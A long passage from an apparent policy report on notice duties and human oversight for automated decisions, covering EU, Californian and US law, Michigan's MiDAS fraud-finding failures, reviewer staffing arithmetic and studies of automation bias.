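A business can refuse opt-outs under some exceptions, for example if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer. It must then explain how to appeal and, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, name the exception it relies on. The rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a California warehouse would have to give its workers this notice if its clerk merely signed off on what the score implied. From July 2027, SB 947 would also require a notice after a dismissal. Neither law requires the employer to notify a worker before dismissing her.

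Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to inform people that they are subject to the system's use. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one applies even when a human makes the decision. The article sets no deadline. Its present-tense wording suggests that people should know while the system is being used on them, though a deployer might argue that it can wait until the decision letter.

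The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires advance notice only in employment. If an employer intends to reject or dismiss someone wholly or partly because of a background report from a reporting agency, it must first give that person a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. The Act does not specify how long the employer must then wait before deciding, but Federal Trade Commission staff have called five business days reasonable.

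Suppose a background report confuses Brandt with her namesake and lists the other woman's conviction. Five days gives her time to notice the error and phone the employer, but probably not to get the report corrected. The agency generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and the employer need not keep the job open until it finishes, so she has to persuade the employer directly. If the employer still rejects her, it must send her a decision notice that names the agency. A lender that refuses a loan because of a credit report owes only the decision notice.

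Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, another US law, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. This deadline is for the lender and does not give the applicant 30 days to object. A lender could refuse someone in two seconds and not tell them until day 29. The applicant can then ask for specific reasons if the letter does not give them, and apply again, there or to another lender, but the Act does not entitle the applicant to a review of the decision.

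| Law | Type of notice | When it is due | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 13 | Pre-use | When the deployer collects data from the person | Check the data, or go elsewhere |
| GDPR Article 14 | Pre-use, but may arrive with the decision | Within one month of obtaining the data, sometimes sooner | Check the data, or contest if the decision has come |
| California privacy rules | Pre-use | By the time of collection; compliance from 1 January 2027 | Opt out, or appeal later if an exception applies |
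| AI Act Article 26(11) | Unclear | No deadline; applies from 2 December 2027 | Depends on when the notice arrives |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, employment | Advance | Before the employer acts; no fixed number of days | Point out mistakes before losing the job |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Decision | Within 30 days of a completed application | Ask for reasons, or apply again |

### How many mistakes a notice can correct

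An advance notice corrects a mistake only if it reaches the person in time, she contests the decision, and the reviewer accepts her objection. We can write this as a chain:

errors corrected = decisions × error rate × share reached in time × share who contest × share of valid contests upheld

In a hypothetical city, software stops 10,000 payments, and 4% of the stops, or 400, are wrong. Notices reach 80% of the 400 people affected in time, or 320. One in ten of them contests the decision, and reviewers uphold 80% of these 32 valid contests. The city therefore corrects about 26 errors, and the other 374 people lose money they should have received.

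A longer notification window mostly increases the share of people the city reaches in time. Suppose that 30 of the 80 people it missed were in hospital or travelling, and the other 50 had moved house. If the city extends the window from two weeks to six, the 30 will find the letter when they get home, but the 50 still won't, because it went to their old address. The city then reaches 350 people and corrects 28 errors instead of 26.

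Extra time may also raise the share of people who contest a decision, since some need a few weeks to see an adviser or get a letter from an employer. If that share went from 10% to 15%, the city would correct 42 errors. The longer window would not make the software more accurate and would do little to make a careless reviewer more careful.

| Change | Reached in time | Contest | Upheld | Corrected, out of 400 |
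|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 80% | 26 |
| Six weeks instead of two | 87.5% | 10% | 80% | 28 |
| Six weeks, and more people contest | 87.5% | 15% | 80% | 42 |
| Notice reaches everyone | 100% | 10% | 80% | 32 |
| Two weeks, with a clearer letter and a reply form | 80% | 30% | 80% | 77 |

In this example, the share of people who contest is the lowest figure, so it has the most room to improve. A letter that names the bakery and includes a reply form could therefore help more than an extra month would, if it tripled the number of people who responded. A deployer should measure its own shares before deciding where to spend money.

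### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Nearly every part of this chain failed in Michigan. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and let it decide fraud cases until August 2015. MiDAS compared benefit records with employers' reports. When an employer reported only total wages for the quarter, the software spread them evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who claimed benefits in January and started a job in March could therefore appear to have worked the whole quarter.

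The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes how MiDAS sent a questionnaire to each person it flagged. People who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email asking them to check their online account, with no mention of fraud or eligibility. The rest got a letter at their last address on file. Because MiDAS searched up to six years back, some of these people had long since stopped claiming benefits and had little reason to check the account or report a move. When letters came back, the agency did not mark the addresses as out of date, so MiDAS kept using them.

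People had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. If they did not answer, MiDAS issued a finding that they had intentionally deceived the agency. The form included a question about why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers. Three of the answers, including "I needed the money", also produced a finding of fraud, even if the person had denied giving false information on purpose.

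MiDAS then issued two decision notices. They had the same title and form number but often different case numbers, and neither referred to the other. In one, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid the person, and in the other it accused the person of intentional deception without explaining why. People had 30 days to appeal, and the notices omitted that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. After that, the agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. If people did not pay, it took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

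In October 2014, the agency mailed a questionnaire to Michelle Davison, one of the plaintiffs. Another letter to the same address came back in November. In December she phoned the agency and gave her new address, a homeless shelter, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire. In January the agency found that she had committed fraud, and she testified that she learned of it only when she lost her tax refund. The court also noted that she did not check her mail consistently and that her online account was visited often, so correct addresses might not have been enough.

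### What the reviews and the courts found

In November 2015 the US Department of Labor found that the state's practices broke federal law. Among other things, the agency did not state clearly why it suspected people, monitor undeliverable email or systematically check whether people had opened their accounts. In April 2016 the state's Auditor General reported that the agency needed to do more to give people the facts and reasoning behind its accusations, and put this problem in its most serious category. The audit also criticised the handling of returned mail.

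The agency later reviewed the 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. According to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those that the computer had passed to an investigator. The 85% figure is better than the 93% error rate that many accounts give, because the 93% comes from an earlier review of only some cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

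In most of the reversed cases, the agency still believed it had overpaid the person but no longer believed that the person had meant to deceive it. Its examiners also overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire. These findings of fraud were mistaken, and they had brought the large penalties.

The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reports 43,928 reversals among fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases. Even if every appeal had succeeded, they would have corrected about 10% of the wrong findings. The rest stood until the state reopened the files after a lawsuit and pressure from federal officials and a member of Congress.

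The lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in April 2015. In January 2017, the judge ordered the state to halt collection until staff had reviewed the cases and sent new notices (Associated Press, 2017). In a settlement the next month, the agency agreed to review automated findings, and it chose to review all of them.

People who wanted compensation had a harder time. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a separate federal case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found strong evidence in 2020 that the built-in procedures "failed to satisfy rudimentary due process requirements". But it refused to let some 67,000 people sue as a group, partly because some had received a confusing letter and others had received none. In 2021, the same judge held that the forms did not give people adequate notice that the agency was accusing them of fraud.

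In 2023 an appeals court ruled that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court reasoned that these four plaintiffs had received some notice and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money, and that no earlier case clearly forbade that arrangement. Because the court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, the ruling is weak support for defending notices like these.

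The state courts were more helpful to claimants. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) held 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages over such violations of its constitution. The parties then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). That was more than eight years after the agency switched off automated fraud findings.

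Grant Bauserman, for whom the state case is named, received his notice and protested in time. The agency still took his tax refund six months later. It looked at what he had sent only after that, then canceled the finding and returned the money. Advance notice gives little protection if the deployer acts before anyone has read the reply.

### Objections to more notice

Businesses opposed California's draft rules. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that they went beyond the privacy agency's legal powers and would harm consumers. The practical worries about notices are their cost, the number people already get, and the warning they give fraudsters.

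Delay may be the largest cost. In the invented city, 9,600 of the 10,000 decisions to stop payments were correct. If each payment is €120 a week, continuing those 9,600 payments for four more weeks of notice costs about €4.6 million, less anything the city can recover, and between 2 and 16 more errors are corrected. On those numbers, the city would do better to find people's current addresses and write clearer letters. Notice still has some value when the decision is right, because a tenant who knows that her support is ending can talk to her landlord.

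This cost arises only if payments are still going out. In many MiDAS cases the benefits had ended before the accusation, so a longer window would only have delayed collection. The cost is also high only if the software is mostly right. If 85% of the city's decisions to stop payments were wrong, four extra weeks would cost the city about €720,000 in payments to ineligible people and would protect thousands of eligible people.

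The MiDAS litigation offers some evidence of notice fatigue. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails and neglected to read letters in her online account. Someone had opened that account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding of fraud. One person's habits prove little about people in general, but a deployer should assume that some people will behave like this. The agency made this more likely by sending an accusation of fraud in the same kind of email as its other messages, with no sign of urgency. It also sent many notices. A University of Michigan law clinic, in a handout that Gerdes reprints, counted up to 30 determinations in a single case.

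It would therefore make sense to send fewer routine messages and make the serious ones look different. A pre-use notice can be short and appear on the application form. An advance notice should have a subject line such as "We plan to stop your payments on 17 May". Adding pages of general information about algorithms to that notice will probably make it worse.

Warning a fraudster is risky when he could move money or destroy records. But a deployer can investigate first and send the advance notice before it decides, and in urgent cases it can briefly hold a payment while it asks for an answer. It can also disclose the facts it relies on without disclosing how it found them. Brandt needs to know about the bakery wages, but not how closely two names must match before the software links them. California's rules let businesses leave out information that would weaken their defences against fraud.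 The risk of warning fraudsters does little to justify what Michigan did, because the agency contacted the people it suspected without telling them clearly what it suspected.

### How to tell that notices are failing

A deployer should count returned mail, which is the easiest sign of failed notice to count, as well as bounced emails and unopened online messages. It should not treat the intended recipients as notified, and should pause the deadline until it has tried another way to reach them. American constitutional law already has a similar rule for public bodies, which must take additional reasonable steps when their chosen method fails. Michigan's *MI HB4982*, a bill from the 2015–2016 session, would have applied the idea to fraud findings. As introduced, it required a second notice by certified mail to anyone who did not answer the first, with 30 more days to appeal before a fine began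 to grow.

The dates of contests are just as informative. If most objections to the city's stops arrive between day 3 and day 17, the letters are probably working. A surge just after day 17 means people are learning of the stop from their bank balance. Very late contests are a worse sign, and a deployer that automatically rejects them discards evidence of the problem. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* reported that some people in Michigan who never got the notice took over a year to find out what had happened, and that the agency was still contesting their requests to reopen their cases.

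When few people contest automated decisions, the decisions may be good, or the people affected may not know about them. Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray, who warned the Department of Labor about MiDAS in May 2015, noticed that people were filing 6.4 appeals per hundred determinations, compared with an average of 8.4 over the previous two decades. Michigan's unemployment agency was issuing far more determinations than before, and Shaefer and Gray thought that confusing notices might be discouraging people from appealing. They also pointed out that people who had moved were missing the 30-day window to appeal.

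Someone has to examine uncontested cases to find out which explanation is right. An auditor could draw 200 of the city's uncontested stops at random and have an official check each one against fresh evidence. The auditor could also phone the people stopped to ask whether they saw and understood the letter, since the file doesn't show whether someone ignored it or never saw it. The sample should include extra cases in which the deployer treated silence as an admission.

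## Giving reviewers a working override

Notices protect only people who read and answer them. A reviewer can also protect those who don't, if she has a working override and enough information and time to know when to use it. The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for providing these between a high-risk system's provider and its deployer.

### What the provider builds and the deployer staffs

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider can build a safeguard into the system where technically feasible, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the company that made the software for Nora Brandt's city could add a button that blocks a stop,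 and could require in the instructions that an official compare dates of birth before accepting a match.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the city, as the deployer, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must follow the provider's instructions, though it may organise its own staff as it likes. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use and promptly tell the provider and the authorities.

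If an official sees that the system has the wrong Nora Brandt but has no way to block the stop, the provider has probably failed. If the system has a button for this but her supervisor has told her not to use it, or has given her 400 files for the day, the city has failed. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, describes a manager who gets an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but has never been told how to make changes in the system. That failure could be the provider's or the employer's.

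Article 26 sets no minimum for the number of reviewers or the time they spend on each case. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that outsiders can see that a deployer assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person can overrule the system. A training certificate is therefore weak evidence that an override works.

Official detail is still scarce. A draft European standard on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The standard is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service, so it will probably help providers more than cities. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on how to comply is to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King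 and colleagues, 2026).

The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under those draft guidelines, adding a human does not take a system out of the high-risk category. If a warehouse avoids Article 22 of the GDPR by giving its clerk real power over dismissals, it has still met only one of its duties under the AI Act.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable reviewers to do, each "as appropriate and proportionate".

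The reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. The city's official should know that the software matches wage records by name and does badly with common names. She should also be able to see that it recommended 300 stops this morning when it usually recommends 40.

The reviewer must be able to remain aware of automation bias. A provider could help by showing her real cases where the software's output looked certain but was wrong. She will probably stop noticing a general warning on the login page after a week.

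A reviewer must be able to understand the system's output. If the screen shows "match: 0.9", she needs to know whether nine out of ten such matches are correct or whether the two names share 90% of their letters.

The reviewing official must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A screen that accepts overrides only for reasons on a fixed menu may not meet this requirement. If the menu offers only "death", "change of address" and "typing error", the official cannot record that the output is about a different woman.

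She must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state", with a stop button or something similar. Someone has to work out beforehand what is safe. For software that ends payments, a safe halt leaves the payments running. Halting software that approves first payments leaves new claimants with no money, so the city needs staff who can approve claims by hand.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call this a loose collection of items. The list describes a stop button in detail but is vague about what understanding the system involves. It names automation bias but not exhaustion or lack of motivation, which also matter. It also covers the system's output without mentioning the input, which would have been a serious gap in Brandt's case, because "Income above the limit" was easy to interpret and followed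 correctly from incorrect data.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who include psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, judge oversight by how well it reduces risk. They argue that a reviewer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does, or what follows from it. She lacks this if the stop button is broken, or if the next overnight run undoes her override.
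- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to choose an action that reduces it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can work so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for everyone concerned. A racist reviewer of university admissions could have the other three and use her override to do harm.

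On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. A deployer therefore cannot fairly blame a reviewer for a mistake that it gave her no time to notice. Sterz and colleagues do not say how fully each condition must be met, and they say that researchers still need to test how particular working conditions affect each one.

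The EDPS adopted the four conditions in its 2025 report but replaced self-control with "agency", which it ties to freedom from fear. The change matters because a well-rested official with full self-control still won't override the system if she expects a reprimand every time she does.

The table shows how Brandt's city could put the conditions into practice. Most of the entries draw on the 2025 report and on the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026. The EDPS wrote the checklist to help EU institutions assess themselves, not as a formal test of compliance.

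| Condition | Job description | Screen | Staffing plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She may override any output and halt the whole system | Block button as easy to reach as the approve button; a way to correct data | Someone with this authority on duty whenever decisions take effect |
| Epistemic access | She knows the benefit rules and the software's known failures | Wage record next to the claimant's file; reasons in plain language | Training before she starts and after each change to the software |
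| Self-control | She has no other tasks while reviewing | Few alerts, no clutter | Maximum number of cases per shift; rotation; breaks after hard cases |
| Fitting intentions | Her purpose is to prevent wrong decisions, not to save money | Neutral colours and wording | No target for payments stopped; a manager outside the savings team |

The EDPS wants reviewers' job descriptions to state explicitly that they have the power to override. If an official has to infer that power from the presence of a button, her supervisor can later tell her that she never had it. The EDPS also wants reviewers to have a formal way to halt the entire system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a wider fault.

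The screen should also let the reviewer see information that the software did not use. In an example from the Dutch draft, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in later than his colleagues, and the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that if reviewers cannot consider such facts, the decision may still be solely automated. This access can conflict with privacy, since the EDPS wants screens to hide sensitive data that the review does not need. One compromise is to keep sensitive records closed until the reviewer has a reason to open one.

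### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a national benefits agency uses the same software as Brandt's city and gets 2,000 recommendations a day. A proper review takes 6 minutes on average. A working day of 8 hours has 480 minutes, so one reviewer can handle at most 80 cases, and the agency needs at least 25 reviewers:

2,000 cases × 6 minutes ÷ 480 minutes = 25 reviewers

This assumes that reviewers spend the whole working day on cases. If breaks, training and questions from colleagues take up 90 minutes of the day, each reviewer can handle 65 cases and the agency needs 31 people at work. If holidays and illness keep them away one working day in six, it has to employ 38.

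An agency with fewer reviewers still gets 2,000 recommendations, so the time per case has to shrink.

| Reviewers at work, no breaks | Cases each | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 100 | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| 10 | 200 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 5 | 400 | 1 minute 12 seconds |

Having 5 reviewers is worse than 72 seconds per case suggests, because an override takes longer than an approval. If 4% of the recommendations are wrong, a reviewer might need 5 minutes to confirm a correct one but 30 for a wrong one, since she has to phone the employer, correct the record and write down her reasons. The average is still 6 minutes. With 25 reviewers, each gets about three wrong recommendations a day and has time to deal with them. With 5, each gets 16, and correcting those would take 480 minutes, her whole day. She would have no time to look at the other 384 files to find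 out which recommendations were wrong, so she could get through all her cases only by approving nearly everything.

The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift. The Dutch regulator names no ideal time per case because the time needed depends on the decision. It suggests going through the process several times with reviewers to see how long they take. A deployer should do this before deciding how many reviewers to hire. If it instead divides the working time of the five reviewers it can afford by the number of cases, it will get 72 seconds per case, regardless of how long a review needs to take.

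### Approving, filtering or monitoring

An agency that cannot pay for 25 reviewers can give fewer cases a proper review.

Requiring a reviewer to approve every case suits decisions that do serious harm and can wait a day, such as ending someone's benefit. It adds cost and delay, and a reviewer who has confirmed several hundred correct recommendations in a row may stop looking closely.

Filtering sends only some cases to a reviewer and lets the rest take effect. If 500 of the 2,000 recommendations reduce or end a payment, reviewing them takes 3,000 minutes and requires 7 people instead of 25.

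The agency could instead let the software choose which cases a person decides. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers, which contains the right one with a probability that the designers set in advance. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. Researchers found that people working with such sets made more accurate decisions on certain tasks.

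Software can assign high confidence to a wrong result. A system that matched records by name, for example, would have treated the two Nora Brandts as a certain match. The EDPS warns that systems often fail to detect cases they cannot handle. The agency should therefore also flag cases by their consequences and by plain facts, such as a missing date of birth or a wage record that contradicts what the claimant declared.

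People whose cases the filter doesn't flag get no review, so the agency should check a sample of those cases. The EDPS gives 10% as an example rate. Checking 10% of the 1,500 unflagged cases would add 150 reviews a day and raise the number of reviewers needed from 7 to 9. The EDPS notes that these checks come after the decision has taken effect. They help people outside the sample only if the agency uses the results to correct the system. The agency should also sample more heavily where mistakes would do more harm.

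One or two people can monitor a large number of cases and halt the system when something looks wrong. They may notice a pattern that nobody would see in a single file, such as 300 stops that all trace back to one employer. Monitoring suits decisions that are quick, minor and easy to undo. It would not have helped Brandt, because one wrong match leaves no pattern. Someone also has to be on duty when the software runs. If it processes cases at midnight and the office closes at five, nobody will be there to halt it.

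These designs work well together. The benefits agency could require approval for every decision to end a payment, filter the reductions, and have one person monitor the total.

### One reviewer or two

The AI Act requires two reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement where they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the uses where a false match can do the most damage.

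The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for any decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. The second reviewer can either check the first's decision or review the case in parallel, with neither knowing the other's view.

Suppose one reviewer catches 70 of 100 wrong recommendations. A second reviewer who is equally good and works independently would catch 70% of the remaining 30, bringing the total to 91. If she sees her colleague's approval and accepts it without checking half the time, the total is about 80. Both totals are optimistic because some mistakes can't be detected from the file, so both reviewers would miss them.

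Adding a second reviewer for all 2,000 cases would double the staff to 50. If 200 of those cases end a payment, reviewing only those a second time takes 1,200 minutes, which requires three more people. When the two reviews are done in sequence, the second reviewer can question the first's reasoning, which the EDPS considers useful when there is time. For ending a benefit, parallel review is probably worth the extra trouble, because the second reviewer is there mainly to notice what the first missed.

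The EDPS advises deployers to write down in advance how to break a tie between reviewers who work separately. A simple rule for decisions that take something away from a person is to proceed only if both reviewers agree.

### Showing the output before or after

A reviewer who sees the system's output first tends to notice the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who becomes more likely to consider a defendant's risk of reoffending high after seeing a high risk score. The agency could avoid this by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own view. The EDPS suggests this order for work that is not urgent.

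Having the reviewer form her own view first takes longer, however. If it adds 2 minutes to each case, the agency needs 34 reviewers instead of 25. Sterz and colleagues also report that people are less willing to accept a system that makes them think first. The agency could use this order only for the decisions that do the most harm.

Hiding the software's output from the reviewer achieves little when she can guess it. If she receives only files in which the software recommends stopping a payment, she knows the recommendation before she opens them. The Dutch regulator suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. Some of her files would then be ordinary, and she would have to read them to find out which.

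How the output is presented also matters. The Dutch regulator warns that a red risk score can imply fraud where there is none, and that a score of 0.5 means little without context. The EDPS wants screens to show how confident the system is. But according to Sterz and colleagues, the evidence that this helps is inconsistent, and a high confidence score may sway the reviewer as much as the recommendation does. A note reading "same name, date of birth missing" would help the city's official more, because it gives her something to check.

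### What makes an override nominal

Reviewers can have the authority, the button and the training to overrule the system and still almost never do it, usually because doing so has a downside for them.

Targets are a common reason. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients reported and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS reports that many did not do so properly, partly because management set targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. At the benefits agency, one override takes as much time as six approvals, so a target of 80 files a day would penalise the reviewers who find the most mistakes.

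Fear of blame can have the same effect. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. They had too much work and no clear guidance on when to make changes. According to their handbook, the system recorded every change, and the Dutch regulator cites an adviser who recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

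The agency was right to record overrides. The EDPS wants deployers to record and analyse all of them, and a provider would struggle to improve its software without knowing where people disagreed with it. The problem is requiring a justification only for overrides. Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer may then accept an output she believes is wrong, because she doubts that she could defend her reasons in a report. The agency could ask for a short reason for approvals too. At 20 seconds each, that would take about 11 hours of staff time a day across 2,000 cases, which is substantial but less than the daily hours of two full-time reviewers.

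The Dutch regulator thinks that organisations should not punish reviewers for getting a decision wrong, but should still check the quality of their work. The EDPS recommends asking why the process let a mistake through before asking who approved it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final Dutch guidance of July 2025 calls for genuine authority to override, manageable workloads and monitoring of override rates.

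Extra steps also discourage overrides, though less visibly. A warehouse clerk who needs a signature to keep a worker, but not to dismiss one, will dismiss more workers. The EDPS checklist could create a similar imbalance because it includes a formal escalation procedure, up to senior management if necessary, for cases where a reviewer disagrees with a high-confidence output. If reviewers have to go through this procedure only when they disagree, many will approve the output instead. The agency could avoid the problem by letting the override take effect at once, so that the claimant keeps her payment while managers discuss the case.

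An employer's interests can also influence reviewers' decisions. The Dutch regulator describes an insurance intermediary that instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals, covering recruitment and lending, in which participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had stated those interests. It is therefore risky to assign oversight to someone whose main job conflicts with it. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview but is also supposed to correct unfair rankings, which may mean inviting people who look weaker on paper.

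### When reviewers have to step in too often

The EDPS warns in its checklist that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm is poorly designed. Deployers should not put such a system into production until they have dealt with the risks.

It gives no figure for "frequent", so a deployer has to work out what its own error rate would mean. At 4%, the benefits agency's software makes 80 wrong recommendations a day. If reviewers catch 70% of them, 24 wrong decisions a day get through, or 6,000 in a year of 250 working days. A second reviewer for every case would cut that to about 1,800 a year at best and cost 25 more salaries. Requiring the software to compare dates of birth might remove most of the errors at almost no cost.

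A system that often hands cases to people may be working as its designers intended, for example if it passes on 500 unclear cases and is right about the other 1,500. The warning concerns systems that give wrong answers and depend on people to notice.

The agency should have someone independent check a sample of recommendations against fresh evidence, and should decide before the launch what error rate would make it switch the system off. A low override rate does not prove that a system is accurate, just as the warehouse clerk's 97% agreement did not show whether she was careful. Managers also have a reason to discourage overrides if they know that too many will take the system out of service.

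When software is accurate, reviewers rarely see a mistake and stop expecting one. The EDPS suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, having them decide some cases without the software, and inserting deliberate errors to see whether they notice.

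## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A reviewer who catches planted mistakes may still do harm by overturning correct decisions. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. If the reviewer overturns 60% of the wrong decisions and 4% of the right ones, she corrects 300 errors but introduces 380, raising the total from 500 to 580.

| | She approves | She overturns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
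| Software was wrong | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Software was right | 9,120 | 380 | 9,500 |

If a reviewer corrects 300 of 500 errors but creates 380 new ones, 580 errors remain, 80 more than there would have been without her.

### The break-even rule

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more than she creates:

error rate × share of wrong decisions caught > (1 − error rate) × share of right decisions overturned

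In the example, the left side is 5% × 60% = 3%, and the right side is 95% × 4% = 3.8%. There are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so for the left side to be larger, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, and she was only 15 times as likely.

| Software's error rate | How many times likelier she must be to overturn a wrong decision | Most right decisions she can overturn if she catches 60% of wrong ones |
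|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |

A reviewer who improved results with last year's software may worsen them after an upgrade, even if she works exactly as before, because fewer of the decisions she reviews are wrong. Sending her only the doubtful cases makes her job easier. If she gets 1,000 of these and 30% are wrong, she corrects more errors than she introduces as long as she is more than about 2.3 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one.

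Reviewers can't correct errors in cases they never see. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food benefits, compares reviewing only the cases that AI flags with adding ordinary review of other cases. When reviewers saw only flagged cases and corrected 60% of the real errors in them, 17 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target. With perfect reviewers, 21 did. Adding ordinary review raised the number to 24, even when reviewers still corrected only 60% of the errors in flagged cases.

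The rule also helps a deployer decide what to improve first. If training raised the reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 80%, 480 errors would remain, hardly better than no review. If her catch rate stayed at 60% but she overturned only 1% of correct decisions, 295 would remain. Asking her to find one piece of outside evidence before each override might achieve that, provided it didn't discourage justified overrides.

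The rule treats all errors as equally harmful, and often they aren't. If all 10,000 decisions end someone's benefit, each error the reviewer corrects lets an eligible person keep the benefit, and each error she creates keeps the city paying someone who doesn't qualify. A city that considers the first kind four times as bad would count 1,200 units of harm prevented against 380 caused, and would keep the reviewer. The weights can also count against a reviewer, as when a judge wrongly overrides a recommendation to release a defendant and jails someone who should have gone home. A deployer should choose its weights before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick ones that make its review look useful.

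### How people respond to wrong advice

Reviewers are far less accurate when they are shown a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

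Training may not be enough to ensure that reviewers catch errors. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT, which then ran the older GPT-4o model. The researchers gave half of the physicians error-free advice and planted serious errors in the advice to the others. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

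In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They were less likely to correct a wrong figure when correcting it took extra work. This suggests that reviewers may let more errors stand in an office where an approval takes one click and an override takes half an hour. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age or other demographic factors did.

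Some reviewers have the opposite problem and ignore good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the European Commission Joint Research Centre study that the EDPS cites, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers then asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose which person to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs drawn from this group, and paid them according to how well an applicant they chose had performed.

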